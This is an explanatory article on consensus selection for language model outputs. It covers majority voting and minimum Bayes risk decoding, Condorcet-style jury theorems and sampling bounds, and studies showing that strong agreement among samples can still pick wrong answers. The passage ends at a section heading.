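# When Consensus Selection Picks Typical, Bland or Wrong Answers

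## What do majority voting and minimum Bayes risk selection choose?

In consensus selection, a program sends a language model the same prompt many times and returns the response that agrees best with the others, without checking it against the facts. For short answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, the usual method is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. For translations, summaries and other longer texts, where two responses rarely match word for word, the corresponding method is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, which returns the response most similar, on average, to the others.

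### Sampling, temperature and coverage

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so a model and a prompt define a probability distribution over all possible responses. A sample is one complete response drawn at random from that distribution.

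Temperature, written T, adjusts the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%, so lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token. At T = 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token and produces the same response every time, so consensus methods need a temperature above zero to get different responses to compare.

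Drawing more than one sample can help because a model may reach a correct answer on some tries but not others. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured it on 128 mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting or from a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Current models do much better on problems like these, but a correct sample still has to exist, and the selection method still has to pick it.

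To estimate coverage for K samples, researchers usually draw a larger number N, count the C correct ones, and compute

1 − (N−C choose K) / (N choose K)

which is one minus the chance that K samples picked from the N are all wrong. The result depends on the temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question from the small model Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with integer answers. At T = 0.6 the samples covered 60.0% of the questions. Pooling samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2 raised this to 73.3%, because some hard questions yielded a correct answer only at particular temperatures. The pool was also about twelve times larger, but size alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature, a few more questions appeared to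 fall, and a check of the reasoning by GPT-5 found that the model had merely guessed the right integer. Coverage computed from final answers therefore includes some luck.

### Counting answers

Majority voting for language models goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, who named it self-consistency. Their program first draws a set of samples (they used 40, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7), each with written-out reasoning that ends in a phrase such as "The answer is 18". It then extracts the final answer from each sample, ignores the reasoning, and counts:

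winning answer = argmax over answers a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer from sample i, 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't, and "argmax" means the answer that makes the sum largest. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, which may be well under half of the total. The formula doesn't specify how to break ties, so a program needs a rule for that, such as picking at random among the tied answers. It also needs an extraction step that treats "12" and "twelve minutes" as the same answer, because otherwise their votes would be counted separately.

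Counting final answers can give a different result from choosing the most probable response. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in it, and there may be very many of them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B took the most probable token at every step, its solution left out the second stop and gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions differed from each other in wording and in the order of the subtractions, but both reached the correct answer of 25 miles.

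Majority voting rests on the hypothesis that correct reasoning, however varied, agrees on its final answer more often than faulty reasoning does. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that response, and got 74.1%. The model assigned similar probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions, so weighting did not improve on a plain count. Majority voting is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it with temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples.

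### Averaging similarities

Majority voting can only pick a winner if some answers are identical. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from neural translation systems. All 1,000 translations were different for 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences and 86.8% of the Nepali-to-English sentences, so a vote on any of these sentences would be a tie.

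MBR selection gets around this by replacing "same or different" with a degree of similarity. For N samples y₁ to y_N, it returns

y* = argmax over samples h of (1/N) Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ)

The function u is the utility function, which scores how similar two texts are. The program scores each sample against every sample in the set, averages those scores, and selects the sample with the highest average. This requires on the order of N² comparisons, which takes a lot of computation when the utility function is a neural network. BLEU and METEOR, two older functions, score overlap in words and phrases, while BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET use neural networks to compare meaning. The method's name comes from decision theory, where "risk" means the expected loss from a choice. Maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected loss when loss is defined as negative utility.

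The idea first appeared in speech recognition. A recogniser that returns its most probable sentence minimises the chance of making any error in the sentence, but users mostly care how many words are wrong. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, illustrate the difference with ten candidate transcripts of someone saying "I'm doing fine". The most probable candidate, at 16%, was "I do inside", in which every word is wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 11%, but it shared words with many other candidates. Those containing "doing" had a combined probability of 49%, and those starting with "by" had 45%. "By doing fine" therefore had the highest expected number of correct words, and it gets only one word wrong. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub had already applied this kind of selection to lists of candidate transcripts in 1997.

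*Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied the method to translation. Kumar and Byrne described the result as a "consensus translation", the one closest on average to all the likely translations. They chose it from a list of the 1,000 best candidates, weighting each comparison by the model's probabilities. Eikema and Aziz replaced the list with random samples, which is the form given above. With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility function, MBR selection averaged 26.0 METEOR points on test sentences in the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, against 24.3 for beam search, the standard method, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step. On the German pairs, MBR selection scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1. Choosing the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with a human reference would have given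 28.9 and 38.3, so for texts too, the samples included better options than the one chosen by consensus.

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that majority voting is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection with an exact-match utility, which is 1 if two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise. With that utility, a candidate's average score is the fraction of samples that share its answer, so the candidate with the highest average has the most votes.

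When exact match applies to whole texts instead of extracted answers, the rule's target is the single most probable text. Kumar and Byrne called this loss function "very harsh" because it penalises a translation with one wrong word as heavily as gibberish.

### One set of samples, several winners

Suppose someone pastes a bus timetable into a prompt and asks a model ten times how long the journey takes. Four samples read the express column and answer 12 minutes. The other six read the right column but differ slightly in their arithmetic, so three answer 20, two answer 21 and one answers 22. The table shows each answer's score under three utility functions: exact match, a looser match that treats answers within one minute of each other as the same, and a graded score of 1 minus a tenth of the difference in minutes.

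| Answer | Samples | Exact match | Within a minute | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.64** |
| 21 | 2 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Majority voting (the exact-match column) returns 12. The graded utility returns 20, because the six stopping-service answers raise one another's scores, and the looser match returns 21. All three methods use the same samples and differ only in how they define agreement. If the true journey time is 22 minutes, all three selections are wrong, although the question counts as solved under coverage. If it is 12, majority voting is right and the other two are wrong.

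The example also gives different values for three notions of "typical". The mode is the most probable value, here 12. The mean is the arithmetic average, 17.2 minutes, which no sample gave and which matches neither bus. The medoid is the member of the set that is closest on average to the others, here 20 by distance in minutes. Jinnai and Ariu (2024) pointed out in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that MBR selection over samples is exactly medoid finding, with negative similarity as the distance. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) describes the selected output as the "single most centered hypothesis".

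Texts can be averaged only through numerical representations such as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) proved that when the loss is the angle-based "cosine distance", the best possible point is the average of the embeddings, rescaled to unit length. There may be no sentence at that point. MBR selection over texts must choose one of the samples, so its output is always something the model wrote, and it is an average only in the sense that it lies near the middle.

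### What the samples stand in for

Similarity to other samples is useful only if those samples stand in for something better. Kumar and Byrne defined the ideal choice using the distribution of human-quality translations, acknowledged that nobody has access to it, and used the model's distribution instead. Every later version of the method does the same.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out what it can cost. They took the human distribution as the judge and derived an upper limit on how far the selected text falls short of the best one. Part of the limit shrinks as the number of samples n grows, at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the samples. The remaining part is

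2 × WD(P_human, P_model)

where WD is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. There is no n in it. The real shortfall may be smaller than the limit, and the proof covers only some utility functions (a version of BERTScore qualifies, COMET does not). Still, the guarantee gives no reason to expect that more sampling will make up for a model with the wrong idea of what people would write.

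Majority voting assumes that the model's most probable answer is the true one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as votes accumulate, the result settles on whichever answer the model makes more probable, right or wrong. Tomov and colleagues derived an inequality showing that when a question has one right answer, the samples are on average at least as far from that answer as from the consensus. In a vote, for example, if the leading answer has 40% of the samples, the correct answer has at most 40%. Scattered samples therefore show that the model is unreliable on the question, but tight agreement alone doesn't show that the consensus is right.

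The substitution causes three kinds of failure. A correct answer that few samples reach gets outvoted, like the lone 22. A text can win because it resembles all the others a little, yet be blander than many of them. When most samples share an error, both rules return it, and the agreement among samples is easy to mistake for confidence.

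## When does adding votes bring the answer closer to the truth?

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form, in which a group chooses between two options, such as "guilty" and "innocent", and one of them is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, independently of whether the other voters are right. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

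With 25 voters, a correct majority needs at least 13 correct votes, so its probability is

Σ (k = 13 to 25) of (25 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k)

At p = 0.6 this comes to about 0.85. At p = 0.4 it comes to about 0.15, which is much worse than asking one voter. The theorem reverses below one half because adding votes brings the share of correct votes closer to p but doesn't raise p. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, compare this to tossing a fair coin, where 100 tosses might well split 60 to 40, but 1,000 will come out closer to even, perhaps 530 to 470.

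In majority voting over a model's responses, each sample counts as one vote, and p is the probability that a sample's final answer is correct.

### More than two answers

A mathematics question can have any number of wrong answers, and List and Goodin proved that the jury theorem carries over to votes among many options. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the likeliest winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters join. They also calculated how quickly this happens, counting only outright wins and no ties:

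| Probability of each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 | almost 1 |

Voters in the last row are right only 35% of the time, yet 101 of them do far better than 101 voters who are right 51% of the time, because their most common wrong answer gets a smaller share of the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer with only 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% all differ from one another.

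The result therefore depends on how p compares with q, the probability of the most likely wrong answer (the rival). To find how many votes a given p and q require, we can score each sample −1 if it gives the correct answer, +1 if it gives the rival and 0 if it gives anything else. Let S be the total over N samples. The rival ties or beats the correct answer exactly when S is zero or more.

Now take any positive number t. The quantity exp(tS) is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever S is zero or more, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the average value of exp(tS). Because the samples are independent, this average is a product of N identical factors:

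P(S ≥ 0) ≤ (p × exp(−t) + q × exp(t) + 1 − p − q)^N

Every positive t gives a valid limit, and the best one makes the bracket as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(t) = √(p/q), which makes t positive provided that p is larger than q. The first two terms then both equal √(pq), and the bracket simplifies:

P(the rival ties or wins) ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)^N

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) follows these steps to the slightly looser form exp(−N(√p − √q)²). Li and Long (2026) use the tighter form in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* and credit it to *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025).

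If a correct answer has p = 0.30, pushing the bound below 5% takes about 30 votes against a rival at q = 0.05 and about 300 against a rival at q = 0.20. The bound is cautious, since a normal approximation puts the real chance of a tie or defeat below 1% at those vote counts, but the tenfold difference shows how many more votes a strong rival can require. The bound also covers only one rival at a time. If the other 70% of samples in the first case split evenly among 14 wrong answers, adding up the bounds for all 14 raises the requirement from about 30 votes to about 50.

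The number of votes needed depends on the sizes of p and q as well as the difference between them. By this bound, a lead of ten percentage points needs about 600 votes when the two answers have 55% and 45%, about 300 when they have 30% and 20%, and only about 110 when they have 15% and 5%. Samples that choose neither answer add no noise to the comparison, so the same lead is easier to detect when fewer samples choose either one.

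If the wrong answer is more probable, p and q trade places, and Li and Long show that the same expression is then an upper bound on the chance of a correct result. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of giving that wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the correct one. A single sample is right 20% of the time, but after 300 votes the correct answer has less than a 5% chance of even tying for the lead.

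In principle, a program could use this to draw more samples where they help, on questions where the correct answer leads narrowly. Li and Long tested the idea on 659 grade-school word problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a few pilot samples to estimate how narrow the lead was on each question. With a target average of nine samples per question, the method made 42 errors, compared with 44 when every question got nine. With a target of five, it did worse than giving every question five samples, with an error rate of 8.0% against 7.0%, because the pilot had used up most of the samples. The pilot samples also don't show whether the answer with a narrow lead is correct.

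### Scattered and concentrated errors

Benchmark records often show only whether each sample was right or wrong. This is enough to calculate coverage but not how often majority voting succeeds, which also depends on whether the wrong samples agree with one another.

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) illustrates this with a question that has 20 stored samples, eight of them correct. Nine of the 20 are drawn at random to vote, and ties are broken at random. If all 12 wrong samples give the same answer, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes, and the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If all 12 give different answers, the record of which samples are right or wrong is the same, but two correct votes are enough, and the vote is right 97.8% of the time.

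Gui and colleagues proved that these two arrangements are always the extremes. Merging two groups of wrong samples can never help the correct answer, and splitting a group can never hurt it. If R is the number of correct samples among the k drawn, voting accuracy therefore lies between

P(R > k/2) + ½ P(R = k/2)

and

P(R ≥ 2) + (1/k) P(R = 1)

and both ends are attainable. Knowing the number of answer options narrows the range, because the wrong samples can then scatter only so far. The upper end now comes from spreading them as evenly as the options allow. With four options, the 12 wrong samples in the example can at best split 4–4–4, and the upper end falls from 97.8% to about 70%.

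Gui and colleagues calculated bounds on the accuracy of nine-vote majorities for 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. They used stored samples from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Right-or-wrong labels alone left ranges 16 to 33 percentage points wide. The models' voting accuracies ran from 39% to 66%, so a range that wide could hide differences between models. The ranges narrowed to between 8 and 14 points when the researchers also recorded how many samples gave no usable answer and how many options each question had. A full count of how often each answer appeared removes the remaining uncertainty.

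Labels are even less informative about whether more votes would help. In one of their constructed examples, two of seven samples are correct. Voting with all seven samples instead of three raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points if the wrong answers split 2–2–1, but lowers it by about 28 points if they split 3–1–1. On SuperGPQA, the true average gain from going from 9 votes to 17 was between 0.2 and 0.6 points, but the labels, even with the two extra counts, could not establish that the gain was positive for any of the four model settings.

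Much of majority voting's success in practice depends on wrong answers being scattered. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half of the samples on only 20%. On more than half of the problems that voting could solve, therefore, at least half of the samples were wrong, but they were spread across many different answers.

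### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Adding votes raises accuracy on questions where the correct answer is the model's most likely one, and lowers it where a wrong answer is more likely. A benchmark contains both kinds of question, and Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that overall accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added.

Suppose every question has two options. On half of the questions a sample is right with probability 0.85, and on the other half with probability 0.40. The accuracy of the vote is then:

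| Votes | Questions with p = 0.85 | Questions with p = 0.40 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | **0.646** |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.645 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.639 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.577 |
| 51 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.537 |

The easy questions gain quickly and soon have nothing left to gain. The hard ones go on losing, and the overall accuracy tends to 0.5, the share of questions on which the correct answer leads. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of votes in a two-group benchmark of this kind. If a share α of the questions is easy, with probability p₁, and the rest have probability p₂, it gives

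K* = 2 × log[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

which comes to about 4 here, between the two best rows of the table. Other mixtures produce the opposite shape. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15 in place of 0.40 and 0.85, accuracy starts at 0.375, dips to 0.354 with three votes and then climbs towards 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also found the rise and fall in real data, when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark. When they separated the questions by difficulty, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and kept falling on the hard ones, as the explanation requires. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a stronger one would find fewer of those questions hard, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose most common answer to some of the questions is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt each of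 two small models on more than half of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

More votes therefore don't always raise accuracy, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that it "improves monotonically with N". Even on a single question, an early improvement doesn't show that more votes will lead to the right answer. Suppose the correct answer has 30% of the probability, one wrong answer has 35%, and the remaining samples all give different answers. Three votes, with ties broken at random, are right 32.6% of the time, slightly more often than one sample, because answers that never repeat can win only on a tie-break. As more votes are added, the 35% answer wins more often, and accuracy on this question falls towards zero.

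### Independent samples can share a wrong mode

Samples are independent when the model, prompt and temperature are fixed, because no response affects another. Dependence between samples therefore doesn't explain these failures, though people sometimes say it does. Bay and Yearick checked for dependence by running five separate sampling sessions on the same 500 problems. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, and the leftover correlation between samples of the same problem was about 0.0007.

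They also report correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, and these are easy to misread. They appear when samples from many questions go into one pool. If someone picks a question at random and sees one correct sample, the question is probably easy, and the next sample is likely to be correct as well. Once the question is fixed, the first sample carries no such news. The pooled correlation matters for a different task, which is estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. There, n samples per question are worth only

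n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ near 0.5, ten thousand samples of each question are worth about two, and anyone who wants a better estimate should add questions instead.

Voting is subject to sampling noise and systematic error. Sampling noise is the chance that the winner among N samples differs from the model's mode, and more samples can make it arbitrarily small. Systematic error occurs when the mode itself is wrong, and more samples don't fix it. Bay and Yearick proved that voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of questions whose mode is correct. For the small Llama model that share was 45%, and voting accuracy had roughly reached it after 64 samples, while coverage kept rising to 88%. They left others to test whether settings that scatter the answers more widely, such as varied prompts, would raise the 45%.

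The same distinction applies to statistical guarantees about a vote. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show how to certify, at a chosen level of confidence, that the winning answer is the model's mode. *CITE* offers a procedure that stays valid even when the program decides during sampling when to stop, and calls this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". Both methods control sampling noise, so a program that meets either standard has learned only what the model tends to answer.

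### Can both premises of a jury theorem be true?

Philosophers had found a similar difficulty in Condorcet's theorem before anyone applied it to language models. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and that their votes are independent. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that the usual defence of these two premises relies on a different notion of probability for each.

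In a particular court case, all the judges see the same evidence and sit in the same room. Since these shared influences are fixed, nothing else connects one vote with another, and it is reasonable to treat the votes as independent. But the judges aren't more likely to be right than wrong if the evidence is misleading, for instance because an innocent defendant has confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer who sees that the evidence points strongly towards guilt may infer that nearly every judge will vote to convict. That shows only that the judges' competence on this case is close to 1 or close to 0, and the observer can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant did it.

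Across court cases in general, misleading evidence is rare, so judges are probably right more often than not, and the competence assumption is reasonable. The independence assumption fails, though, because if 99 judges have got a case wrong, its evidence is probably misleading and the hundredth will probably get it wrong too.

Sampling from a language model fits this pattern closely. Samples on a single question are independent by construction, but we can't tell whether the correct answer is the most likely one without already knowing it. If 95% of the samples agree, p is about 0.95 if their answer is right and at most about 0.05 if it is wrong. Across many questions, the model may well be right most of the time, but the samples' correctness is correlated when the questions are pooled.

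Dietrich finds it plausible that groups judge better than individuals or smaller groups, but objects to the claim that a large enough group is almost certain to be right. He and Spiekermann later proved a theorem with this more modest conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The theorem assumes that votes are independent within each case, but lets competence vary from case to case. The chance of a correct majority still rises with the size of the group, but its limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Bay and Yearick found the same ceiling for repeated sampling on two-option questions.

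Even the modest version requires competence to lie any given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below. The two-group benchmark fails this condition because half of its questions have p = 0.40 and none have p = 0.60, and a large vote does worse on it than a single sample. Whether a real set of questions meets the condition can be checked only by collecting samples on questions with known answers. These samples give an estimate of how often the model's mode is correct on questions of that kind, but they don't show whether it is correct on a particular new question.

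## How often is the agreed answer wrong, and does strong agreement help to tell?

Several researchers have sampled models' responses to questions with known answers and counted how often the most frequent answer was wrong. Bahuguna, in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, did this for all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered each question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. The most frequent answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

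Bahuguna also used the term "backfire" for questions where a vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna had first explored 47 questions, then fixed a prediction that voting would backfire on at least 33% of the other 151. The rates on those 151 were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy over all 198 questions, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

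### Why most questions can lose while the average rises

Suppose a test has three questions with four options each. On two of them, 20% of samples are right and 50% give the same wrong answer. On the third, 45% are right and no wrong answer gets more than 30%. With enough votes, accuracy approaches zero on the first two questions and 100% on the third. Voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions, but raises the average from 28% to 33%.

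This can happen because a question can lose only the accuracy it started with. If a wrong option leads, the correct one has less than half of the samples and often far less, so the loss stays below 50 percentage points. The correct option can lead with little more than a quarter of the samples, and voting can then add almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the worst loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 and 70 points, respectively. The count of harmed questions overstates the harm because a fall from 2% to zero counts as backfire just as a fall from 47% does. For a question drawn at random from this benchmark, voting is more likely to give the correct answer than a single sample is.

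Qwen's gain came entirely from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier for it. Voting raised its accuracy on those from 0.42 to about 0.53. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had held back, its accuracy was 0.318 with either one sample or 64.

A program that knew the best number of samples for each question could do better than one that always votes. Bahuguna put the ceiling at 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama, then lowered the estimate because those figures used the same samples to choose the best number and to score it. The lower estimate is perhaps 10 to 12 points above a single sample for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Plain voting gains 3 of those points for Qwen and 4 for Llama.

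### Three signals that failed to find the harmed questions

To get any more of that improvement, a program needs a sign that voting will go wrong on a particular question. The possible sign that takes the least computation is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, returns their winner if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a full vote of 64. Its accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, about the same as voting every time, and none of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. The rule had little room to improve accuracy because when six of eight samples agree, their winner is usually also the winner of 64. It mostly returned the same answers with fewer samples (40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, instead of 64).

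A more direct test is to group the questions by agreement rate and count how often the winner was correct:

| Agreement rate | Qwen: questions | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: questions | Llama: winner correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

When Qwen's answers agreed strongly, the agreed answer was more likely to be right, but it was still wrong almost half of the time. For Llama, strong agreement was no guide to whether the answer was right. Bahuguna stresses that Llama did worse in the group with the strongest agreement than in the group with the weakest, but the difference was two percentage points and could easily be chance, because the strongest group had only 35 answers, 10 of them correct.

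The next candidate was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. Bahuguna's program averaged entropy over each whole response and stopped early when the average was low. This didn't raise accuracy above full voting either. Bahuguna later worked out that this was because the rule measured how predictable the wording was. The answer letter was only one token in a response that averaged 602, and the average entropy was 0.2232 with that token and 0.2237 without it.

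Bahuguna therefore sampled Qwen again and compared the probability of the answer letter alone with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the letter follows almost automatically, and this ratio no longer reflects any doubt about the reasoning.

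Across questions, the letter odds contained some information about correctness, passing a high threshold in 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. Within questions that had both correct and incorrect samples, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). Only the within-question comparison could help a program choose between conflicting samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* had made this distinction earlier, and all the signals it tested beat chance within questions. Bahuguna never built a voting rule from the letter odds, so a rule that combines them with something else might still work.

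In the first of the paper's three versions, Bahuguna attributed the failures of both agreement and entropy to confidence not tracking correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this explanation in the second version, after tracing the entropy failure to the averaging, and left the failure of agreement unexplained. In the third version, Bahuguna withdrew support for a result on estimating the best number of votes from a few samples, because the original records were missing and the three verdicts held in only 8, 14 and 14 of 20 reruns. Bahuguna also refused to score a replication on another model in which 29% of the responses had hit the length limit, because the remaining responses would have favoured questions that the model finishes quickly. The backfire rates held up under all these checks, and Qwen's count stayed between 109 and 113 questions when ties were broken randomly in different ways. However,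 the rates come from one benchmark and two models, and Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Many programs use the agreement rate to decide whether to accept an answer, pass the question to another model or decline to answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this practice with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0, and each batch of 50 is one entry in the data.

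Ding calculated the rank correlation between an entry's agreement rate and whether its winning answer was correct. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark it ran from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was always informative and never strongly so. It worked better on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). On GPQA the models compared as follows:

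| Model | Winner correct | Average agreement | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those entries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 40% | 0.76 | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| mini | 52% | 0.82 | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 0.79 | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 0.89 | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than mini. Its agreement rate was at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and the selected answer was wrong on 48% of those, so roughly 70% of its wrong answers were at or above that threshold. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found 227 gpt-4.1 entries on GPQA where all 50 samples gave the same answer, which was correct in 59% of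 them.

Some of this agreement may be about an option's letter more than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, mini's voted accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.29 and gpt-4.1's from 0.46 to 0.39. Mini's winning answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions. The drops are uncertain with so few questions, but they suggest varying the order of the options between samples as a simple check. Ding also suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

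Agreement also depends on the prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample batches from mini on the same GPQA question, with prompts written by different participants. The winning answers differed 40% of the time, and still differed 17% of the time when one batch had an agreement rate of 0.98 or more. Sampling noise can't account for that 17%, because an answer with 98% of the probability would almost never lose a second vote of 50 samples. A nearly unanimous vote may therefore show only how the model answers one wording of the question.

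The course participants didn't record which version of each model they had used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and dated versions. Again, gpt-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than mini's (0.89 against 0.82), although both models were 48% accurate. A small check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement rate of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Ding interprets this as a sign that the largest models tend to be overconfident. But the overall accuracies, 58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, differ by only about two questions, which is too few to show that Opus was less accurate.

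None of this shows that agreement is a worse guide to correctness than the alternatives. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding also asked mini to rate its confidence and measured the probability it gave to its answer being true. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for these two signals, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the three.

### Errors that every sample repeats

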